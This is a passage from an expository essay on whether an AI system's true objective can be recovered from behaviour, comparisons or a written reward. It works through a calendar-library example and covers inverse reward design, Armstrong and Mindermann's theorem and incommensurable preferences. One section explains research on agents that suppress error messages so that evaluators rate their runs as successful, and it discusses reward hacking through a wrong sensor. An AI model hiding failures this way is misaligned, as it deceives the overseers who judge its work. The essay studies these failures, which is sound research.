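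The possibility that no reward fits both situations is useful because it means the evidence can show that the model is wrong. If no single reward explains what the maintainers do both in a quiet month and in the week before a release, then either the learner has misunderstood how they choose or their preferences have changed. Cao and colleagues note that in practice, when the two situations barely differ, small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward. In the example, the learner finds the reward for submitting after review by dividing the change in the log-odds of waiting by the change in γ, which gives 0.48 / 0.4 = 1.2. If the two discount factors had been 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds would have changed the answer by 1.

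### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Behaviour is only one kind of evidence. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns a reward from their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what the main kinds of evidence reveal about the true reward. They treat each kind as a function that takes the true reward and returns the data it would generate. If two rewards generate the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. The table gives their results for a single environment and unlimited data.

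| Evidence | Changes to the reward that leave the evidence the same |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour, using every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average |
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the start; changes to steps that no run can reach |
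| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; changes to unreachable steps |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same as for noisy comparisons, plus multiplication by a positive number |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | Changes to impossible steps and multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

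Comparisons of parts of runs reveal more than comparisons of complete runs, because shaping cancels over a complete run but not over part of one. Bowling and colleagues could determine a reward up to scale for the same reason.

Noisy evidence reveals more than error-free evidence when mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options grows. The usual model, called *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the runs and β measures the person's reliability. With β = 1, a maintainer picks the better of two patches 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 88% of the time if it is better by two. The learner can therefore infer how much better a patch is from how often the maintainer picks it. A maintainer who never made a mistake would reveal only which patch was better. Skalse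 and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on the noise having exactly this form, and that real people's demonstrations rarely match it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of evidence leaves less uncertainty about the objective than either kind alone, if each settles something the other leaves open. The benefit is limited within one environment, because most kinds of evidence leave similar things open. Combining evidence from several environments is more promising.

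### When the ambiguity does no harm

A learner that cannot find the exact reward may not need it. Skalse and colleagues count leftover ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same answer for that use. Almost all the sources in the table are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment the evidence came from, because neither shaping nor moving reward between the outcomes of one action changes which policy is best there.

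Error-free comparisons of outcomes are an exception, because they show only the order of the outcomes. If a maintainer ranks three outcomes, rewards of 11, 5 and 0 may fit the ranking, but so will 6, 5 and 0. An even chance of the best or worst outcome averages 5.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the learner cannot tell from the ranking whether the maintainer would prefer that gamble or the middle outcome for certain.

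The same ambiguity can be harmless in one environment and serious in another. If releasing a patch is equally likely to lead to a quiet week or a flood of complaints, rewards of 2 for the quiet week and 0 for the complaints average 1. Rewards of 1 and 1, or of 102 and −100, have the same average, and all three pairs produce the same behaviour. If better tooling then raises the chance of a quiet week to 90%, the averages become 1.8, 1 and 81.8. With other starting rewards, the new average could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the evidence doesn't determine how reward is divided between outcomes, the learned reward can't be relied on to evaluate any action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

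This does not contradict Cao and colleagues' success in using two environments, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action and are the same in both environments. If the maintainers care about outcomes, changing the probabilities changes the average reward of releasing a patch, so the rewards are no longer the same in both environments. Changing only the discount factor avoids this problem.

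Other researchers have aimed for less than the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that a learned reward will transfer to new conditions if the training environments vary enough, even when they don't fully determine the reward. They vary enough if their transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the rest. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) treats an estimate of another player's reward as good enough if it predicts roughly the same best responses. Observing a single fixed pair of policies can be too little to meet even this standard.

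"The true objective" can therefore be recoverable for one purpose but not for another. Someone who wants the calendar library's repair system to keep doing what it does now needs to know less about its objective than someone who wants to use it on a different project.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write the reward themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, *inverse reward design*, treats that reward as an observation about what the designer wants. The system interprets the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The designer chose it because it worked well in those situations, so another reward that would have worked equally well there is just as likely to be the true one.

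To make this precise, they describe each run by a list of features φ, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses, and suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ. The designer writes down weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the runs that a robot following w̃ would produce in M̃. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

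Designers are therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment, and β says how skilled they are. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃.

Suppose there are only two such rewards. With "avoid grass", the robot crosses no grass in training, and with "ignore grass" it crosses two cells. The true weight for grass is either −1 or +1, which seem equally likely at first, and β is 1. The designer writes "avoid grass" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, if the true weight is −1, and with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, if it is +1. A robot given "avoid grass" should therefore be 88% confident that the true weight is −1.

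The training environment has no lava, so the robot crosses none whichever reward the designer writes. The weight for lava is always multiplied by zero and drops out of the calculation. After the inference, the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava as before. Similarly, if tests for the calendar library covered only real dates, a system could infer from them what to do about 31 January, but it would have to treat the right response to 45 January as unknown.

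Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation, since it requires planning the robot's behaviour under every reward that the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. The first uses a random sample of possible rewards. The second plans the robot's behaviour under the written reward in the training environment, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where β is larger for a more skilled designer.

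The robot must then act on its uncertainty, so it plans for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights. Maximising the average reward over all the plausible weights would amount to using the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Adding a constant to the rewards under one set of weights does not normally change which action is best, but it can change the worst-case choice. For example, if all of an action's features are zero, its value is 0 under every set of weights, and the robot will choose it over another action unless the other is better under all of them. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point for measuring rewards, and the average features from training worked best.

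"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland, measuring the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the first version, the robot had a feature for lava but the designer had never seen any. In the second, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings of lava, which one of them registered as the target. This imitates reward hacking, because a robot could score well by relying on the wrong sensor. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design touched lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

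In two harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the first version, the designer fitted this reward directly to 1,000 examples of each terrain, and the results were much like those in the simpler tests. In the second, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used the labels. Both kinds of robot did worse in this second version, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

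These results support the weaker rule, that a written reward may not cover the whole intended problem, more directly than the claim that a true objective can be recovered. The robot avoided lava because it had learned that the written reward was uninformative about lava, not that lava was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer more questions. They also note that the method cannot work well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. In the experiments they did, because the researchers had defined the true reward themselves. The researchers did not test the method on human designers, who may make more systematic mistakes than the model allows.

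### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

So far, the people who supply the evidence have known what they were judging, but maintainers who skim a long patch may not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with the favourable case, in which evaluators see everything and their noisy comparisons determine the total reward of every run up to a constant. It then considers evaluators who see only an observation, such as a log file, and form a belief about what happened in the run. These evaluators compare the total rewards they expect given their beliefs.

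In one example, an agent that can suppress error messages tries to install graphics software. If the installation fails and the log shows the error, the evaluator marks the run down. If the agent hides the error, the evaluator may think it never attempted the installation, and so prefer that run. A system that takes this feedback at face value learns to produce runs that look good. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what the system could learn if it knew what evaluators believe after each observation.

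Their theorem identifies what remains ambiguous. A change to the rewards of individual states can change the total reward of each run. If the changes in the totals average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes, the feedback stays the same and the system cannot detect the change. If every undetectable change leaves all the totals the same, the feedback determines the total rewards up to a constant.

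The feedback in the graphics example leaves the objective ambiguous, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, a value of 5 for each fits the feedback as well as 0 for leaving error messages on and 10 for suppressing them. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, because the rewards that fit the evidence make different behaviour optimal.

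In a similar example, the system can infer the values despite the evaluator's uncertainty. An agent should install two Python packages, and the log shows nothing about the second, whether the agent installs it successfully or skips it. Raising the value of one case and lowering the value of the other could leave the evaluator's average unchanged. But rewards belong to states, and any set of state rewards that made this trade would also change the value of some run whose log the evaluator interprets correctly. The feedback on that run would reveal the change.

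Lang and colleagues simulated two versions of each example. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of the four simulations. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in both versions of the Python example and one version of the graphics example. They attribute the success in the graphics example to luck, since by their theory the feedback was ambiguous there too. They also prove that when the feedback is unambiguous, small errors in the system's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

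People can't realistically hold beliefs about every detail of a run, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that they judge by a few features. One of their examples suits the calendar library well. A reviewer scores pieces of code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One piece contains a security hole, but the reviewer misses it and sees only valid code. If the reviewer notices no security hole in any of the other pieces either, nobody can infer from the scores how much security matters, and even a reward that favours security holes fits them perfectly.

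Adding one more piece of valid code, with a security hole that the reviewer notices, solves the problem. The system subtracts the score of the piece with the missed hole from the score of the new one, and the difference is the value the reviewer places on security holes. The earlier mistake doesn't distort the result, because the system has an accurate model of what the reviewer believed and uses it to interpret the score. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible run are a weighted combination of the features that the reviewer believed were present in the examples.

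The system needs information about which security hole the reviewer noticed and which one they missed. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, let alone an exact model of their beliefs. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but did not test this.

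## The case that behaviour alone never singles out one objective

A learner can infer a good deal about what the maintainers of the calendar library want if it has an account of how they make mistakes. But people forget things, plan too few steps ahead and overrate their own chances, and nobody has a full account of when they do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner that must work out a person's errors and goals at the same time can find out nothing about the goals without further assumptions.

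### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the planner p maps any reward function to the policy the person would follow if they had that reward function. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

The learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. Cao and colleagues could determine the reward by watching the same agent in a second situation, but only because they already knew the agent's planner.

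The central theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose the maintainers reject sloppy patches during the week but accept them late on Fridays. They may want good code but be too tired on Fridays to insist on it, or they may want an easy life and be strict until then only because they fear their colleagues. By the theorem, their behaviour is also compatible with wanting the library destroyed and being very bad at destroying it.

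Three compatible pairs are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit the behaviour perfectly and are useless as accounts of a person:

- *An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.* The planner returns π for every reward, and every outcome is worth 0. The maintainers want nothing and act as they do anyway.
- *A greedy planner with a reward for following π.* The reward is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The maintainers are perfectly rational, and accepting sloppy patches on Fridays is exactly what they want.
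- *An anti-greedy planner with a penalty for following π.* The reward is −1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Everything the maintainers do is a mistake.

The sensible explanation, in which a planner p pursues a reward R, has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, the observed behaviour. Evidence that fits "they want good code and sometimes slip" therefore also fits "they want bad code and nearly always slip".

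A system that acts on the wrong reward can do great harm. *Regret* is the gap between the best policy's return and the return of the policy followed. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy has, under some reward function, a regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Suppose returns under R run from 0 to 10, the widest range that any reward function allows, and the system's policy earns 6. Its regret is 4 if the true reward is R and 6 if the true reward is −R. These two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to human behaviour because that behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

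Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here the extra premise is a claim about the planner.

### An agent with two buttons

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of an agent simple enough to describe completely. The agent, H, can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outside observer controls a switch, X. H starts by pressing B(0) repeatedly and changes to the other button whenever the observer presses X. After a large number of turns, H shuts down.

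Armstrong suggests three natural rewards for H. To see how they differ, suppose H presses a button 100 times and the observer presses X once, after H's 60th press.

| What H wants | What X would then be | H's score | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses of B(0) | Coercive brain surgery | 60 | Stop anyone from pressing X |
| Presses of B(1) | Release from tiresome social obligations | 40 | Press X at the start, then guard it |
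| Presses of B(0) until X changes, then B(1), and so on | A switch for which button gives pleasure | 100 | Nothing |

Even with complete information about H, we can't tell from the algorithm which row is right. Armstrong argues that everyone has something like X, because drugs, propaganda or surgery could change what anyone does. If we call one change a liberation and another an assault, we are already assuming a view of what the person wanted.

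Several readers objected to the example. One asked why we shouldn't just say that H has no reward, and compared H to a retractable pen, which writes or doesn't depending on a button and wants nothing. This reader proposed reserving the term "reward" for agents that predict the results of their actions and pick the best by some measure, as a chess computer does. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially unexamined ones, behave much like H and its buttons. His reply seems a fair description of people, but it partly supports the objection, because if some of a person's values are like H's, there may be no true reward behind them to find.

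### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually respond by preferring the simplest. Armstrong had expected this to work for rewards too. The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing.

The argument that choosing the simplest pair fails starts with the policy, which any compatible pair produces when its planner is run on its reward. A short addition to a program for the pair makes it a program for the policy, and another short addition turns that into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for instance, needs only a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs. If each short addition takes 100 bits and the simplest compatible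 pair takes a million bits, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

How short the additions are depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the additions stay below some limit that seems intuitively low enough. The proof is rigorous once such a language is given, but defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, so the general claim is only semi-formal. It is plausible for ordinary languages, where picking the largest number takes a short loop.

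A larger gap is that the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are *nearly* the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior might still favour it over the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann need it to be much longer than the shortest, which they conjecture and support with qualitative arguments. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to include judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and individuals, and can change when a person hears an argument.

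These considerations show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for human behaviour, which must also be very long. The same reasoning would count against physics, where an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would fit all the evidence. Most people would still expect a preference for simplicity to lead to the real laws.

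The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. One of the two explanations needs extra minus signs, but which one may depend on whether the language they are written in has a built-in instruction for finding the largest number or the smallest, and that has nothing to do with the maintainers.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner is still among the simplest when running time counts as well as length, since it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them. In a note on a later version of Armstrong's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the penalties used in machine learning to keep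 models simple, though Shah thought it suggestive.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a model of the planner, such as noisy rationality, and hope that a roughly right model gives a roughly right reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) test this hope mathematically. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

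If the learner has the person's discount factor wrong by any amount, it provably cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds for all the standard models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The cause is potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out only at the discount factor they were built for. Suppose an agent can submit a patch now for a reward of 1 or wait a step and submit it for 1.2. Shaping can subtract 90 from the reward when the agent starts to wait and add 100 a step later without affecting an agent whose discount factor is 0.90. But for a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89, waiting is worth 1.068 without these additions and only 0.068 with them, so waiting is better under one reward and submitting at once is better under the other. The agent waits under both rewards, so the learner draws the same conclusion from its behaviour in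 each case and must be wrong in one of them. Larger additions can make the disagreement arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an error of 0.01 would be good. They prove the same result for small errors about where actions lead. In one of their examples, two rewards both favour moving right on slippery ground, where a step often goes diagonally, but on firm ground one favours right and the other left.

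Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Suppose a maintainer chooses noisily, with a reliability of 1, and values one patch 0.001 points above another. The maintainer picks that patch 50.025% of the time. With the opposite preference, the figure would be 49.975%, and no realistic record of choices would be enough to tell the two preferences apart. Skalse and Abate admit that such faint preferences may be rare, but they show that setting a minimum size for rewards does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward large without changing which policies it favours.

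Some errors in modelling a person's behaviour are harmless. For example, a learner that misjudges how noisy the person is will get the scale of the reward wrong but still rank policies correctly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which errors are harmless under the standard models. If the goal is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the goal is to rank all policies, the only harmless error under that model is a wrong noise level. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, no error in that assumption is harmless.

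These are worst-case results. One awkward pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if the learner would do well on most others, and the maintainers' true reward is very unlikely to deduct 90 points for waiting for a review. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward is not among them. They also report a 2021 empirical study in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, though there is no general guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

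### Agreement about mistakes

An obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people infer goals from behaviour all the time. Nearly anyone who watched the maintainers for a month would say that they want working software and get careless when tired, not that they want the library destroyed.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and use it to support their argument. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so observers who agree must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They propose these assumptions as a remedy, and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, will settle the rest.

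Some candidate assumptions are easy to state. A system could assume that any decision the maintainers undo within a week was a mistake. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed assuming that people learn. A small child offered a cupcake and a cricket may eat the cricket at first and cry. If by the fiftieth offer the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, the child probably prefers cupcakes, and the early choices were errors.

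People disagree about how many such assumptions a system would need. In the discussion of the later version, another reader argued that ordinary examples would help a great deal. For instance, someone who uses a knife to make a sandwich, when they could have hurt themselves, has given evidence against the reversed reward. Armstrong agreed that a few bits of information eliminate the degenerate pairs and the reversed reward, but said a vast number of other wrong rewards remain, many of them simpler than the right one. On this view, adding examples until only the right reward remains amounts to writing that reward by hand. The reader answered that a reasonably large set of examples should generalise, as it does elsewhere in machine learning. Neither gave a proof, and they did not reach agreement.

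Assumptions can also be wrong, even one that sounds as safe as "people are better than chance at getting what they want". Another participant asked what would follow if human activity were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would. A system that held to the assumption would conclude that people wanted that future. Learning the planner from data instead has proved difficult. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical problems.

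### Whether language models already have the assumptions

Large language models may remove the need to write the assumptions down. They train on enormous amounts of text in which people apologise, make excuses, regret purchases and tell each other what they should have done. To predict such text well, a model has to predict which acts people will call mistakes. Given the maintainers' history, a model trained this way would presumably attribute the Friday patch to tiredness, as a human reader would.

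This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. A maintainer who regrets the patch might write "I was tired and shouldn't have merged that", but so might one who is pleased with it and wants to avoid blame. Treating the sentence as evidence of regret assumes that people are usually sincere and usually right about themselves. If language models solve the problem, they do so by learning that assumption from the way people write about each other, which is the kind of remedy Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

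The more serious doubt is about whose assumptions a model absorbs. The disagreements that Armstrong and Mindermann list, between cultures and within a single person, all appear in the text, so a model might reproduce whichever verdict the wording of a question makes most likely. Someone who trusts the models can answer that the disagreements concern hard cases and that agreement on easy ones already rules out most of the absurd rewards. A model may also predict human verdicts accurately without acting on them. That is a serious problem for alignment, but it is separate from whether the verdicts can be recovered from the model.

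Recent research on the models' own choices is only indirectly relevant to this. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that the models it tested made consistent, outcome-driven decisions but did not replicate human thinking. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which surveys work up to June 2026, reports that models' choices fall at various points between human biases and economic rationality. It also reports that models discount the future more steeply than people do and are more easily swayed by nudges.

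This counts against using a language model as a ready-made human planner, especially given what Skalse and Abate proved about discount factors. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise human mistakes, since a chess coach can spot a beginner's blunder without being prone to it. A better test would have models separate mistakes from preferences in unfamiliar cases, then compare their answers with what the people involved concluded on reflection. It is reasonable to think that language models contain many of the assumptions people share, but we don't yet know whether these are accurate and stable enough to identify an objective.

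### Unrecoverable or non-existent

Armstrong opens the post about H by claiming that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. The theorem makes the weaker claim that if a person is a planner with a reward, their behaviour cannot reveal which reward it is. The reward may still be definite, just as two numbers may each be definite even if we know only that they add up to 10.

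Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a person has an objective but her behaviour doesn't reveal it. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or it may be that she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that she will lose. Her goal for the hand could therefore be to win or to lose, and she would call in either case.

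If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. A program that calls when the cards give it a better than even chance of winning is after the money, while one that judges its chances from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half is after Bob. This reading assumes that the part of the program labelled as a card estimate really is one, and a human brain does not come with even the labels. Still, the code is a kind of evidence that the theorem does not cover, and so is Alice's own account of what she wanted, if one believes her.

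H is a different case, because three candidate rewards remain even after reading all of its code. A theorem about what observers can infer does not settle whether the maintainers are more like Alice or more like H. The claim that the maintainers have no single objective needs a separate argument, for instance that their preferences are incomplete.

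## The case that many tasks have no single objective to recover

Suppose the maintainers of the calendar library never made mistakes and answered every question about their wishes honestly. Nobody would then need to separate their goals from their errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be done from behaviour alone. The maintainers' answers might still not add up to a single objective. They might have no ranking for some pairs of repairs, or a ranking that changes from month to month or forms only as they choose. They might also have left part of the task undecided, or disagree about it among themselves. Each possibility supports an argument against a single true objective, and the arguments apply to different tasks.

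### Two repairs and a range of weights

Suppose the maintainers score repair plans from 0 to 10 on the speed of the resulting code and on its clarity. Plan A scores 8 for speed and 3 for clarity, or (8, 3), and plan B scores (4, 7). With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on clarity, the totals are

A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w

The maintainers care about both qualities but have not settled exactly how much of one they would trade for the other. Any weight on speed from 0.3 to 0.7 seems acceptable to them, and none seems better than the rest. Plan B wins by 6.1 to 4.5 at a weight of 0.3, but plan A wins by 6.5 to 4.9 at 0.7. Neither plan wins throughout the range, so the maintainers prefer neither.

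As with the three-line fix and the careful rewrite, a small improvement shows that the two plans are not tied. Suppose a programmer speeds up plan A a little, so that it scores (8.5, 3). Plan B still wins when speed has a weight of 0.3, by 6.1 to 4.65, and plan A still wins at 0.7, by 6.85 to 4.9. If the weight were fixed at 0.5, the plans would have tied at 5.5 before the improvement, and plan A would now win with 5.75. With the whole range of weights, even a perfect 10 for speed would not let plan A win at every weight, because plan B would still win at 0.3, by 6.1 to 5.1.

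Philosophers call this the small improvement test, and they call two options that are neither ranked nor equal *incommensurable*. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, and a slightly greater chance of being useful to the Free French would not have settled the choice. Wang uses a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the person to a jury, with one juror for each acceptable way of ranking the options. The person has a preference only when the jurors agree.

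The jurors agree about a great deal. Plan C scores (9, 0) because its code is very fast but unreadable. Its total, 9w, is less than plan A's at every weight below 0.75, so the maintainers prefer A to C even though C is faster. Engineers often deal with several aims by finding the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without a loss on another. If A, B and C are the only plans, all three are on the front. As Wang points out, the front therefore cannot be used to distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or a tie.

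One of Wang's examples is a study of how far donated livers should travel to reach sicker patients. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and discarded those that did worse on every count. They left policy-makers to choose among the rest, which traded total deaths against fairness between regions. Once policy-makers choose a rule, the software ranks every patient, but this is no evidence that anyone had a complete ranking beforehand.

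*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that such gaps are common enough to matter for AI. It gives the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites empirical studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. If so, a utility function can only approximate what people want.

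The usual way of collecting preferences hides these gaps. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note that people who rate chatbot answers normally have to pick one of two and can't say they are incomparable. Suppose a maintainer repeatedly has to choose between plans A and B and picks each half the time. The maintainer also splits evenly between B and an improved version of A, but picks the improved A over the original 88% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer that A and B have equal scores, that the improved A and B also have equal scores, and that the improved A scores two points higher than A. No set of scores fits all three conclusions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in this position will look irrational under the learner's assumptions,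 though the inconsistency comes only from forcing a choice between incomparable plans.

### Whether the gap is only ignorance

The best reply is that a correct weight exists but the maintainers don't know it. If the correct weight on speed is 0.56, then plan A is better, by 5.8 to 5.32, and the range from 0.3 to 0.7 only reflects their uncertainty. Wang describes this view, called *epistemicism*, as a minority position among philosophers and rejects it, but concedes that choices alone can't clearly distinguish a person with incommensurable options from one who is uncertain. Both hesitate and may choose differently on different days.

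Wang argues against epistemicism that Sartre's student would still have found the choice hard if he had known exactly how useful he would be as a soldier and how much his mother would suffer. That is probably true, but an epistemicist can reply that the student would still not have known how much each consequence matters.

A more serious difficulty for the reply is explaining what would make 0.56 the correct weight. Objective moral facts, if they exist, might determine how a son should weigh his mother against his country. It is much harder to believe that any fact determines how volunteers should weigh speed against clarity in a calendar library. The volunteers seem free to choose the weight, and they have chosen only a range. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) takes the strongest view. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it holds that when fundamental values such as liberty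 and equality conflict, "there is no right weighting to know".

Epistemicism is also a weaker defense of the true objective than it first appears. If even the maintainers cannot discover the correct weight, the objective exists but nobody can recover it, which is enough to make the strong claim true.

Another option is to treat the range itself as the thing to be learned. Researchers already have suitable notation, including utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. If the maintainers accept any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, a system that learned this range would have learned all of their wishes on this point, so the intended problem could be definite without being a single ranking. In practice, the ends of the range are probably blurred, since few people could say why 0.3 was acceptable and 0.29 was not.

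### Replacing preferences with norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They propose that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help to negotiate them. They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom say which answer they would personally enjoy. Their judgements are evidence about a standard, not about the rater's own reward function.

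For general-purpose assistants, the standard would be a good assistant. A good assistant recognises when a choice is hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed choice without making it for them. In the calendar library, the standard might be a good contributor, who fixes the reported fault, avoids breaking other people's programs and explains any change that might surprise them.

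Wang objects that the norms for a role can themselves lead to incommensurable options. A good contributor writes code that is both fast and clear, but this norm does not settle the choice between plans A and B, and neither did the maintainers' preferences. Spizzirri makes the same objection to telling a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, since this instruction does not specify which value should prevail when the two conflict.

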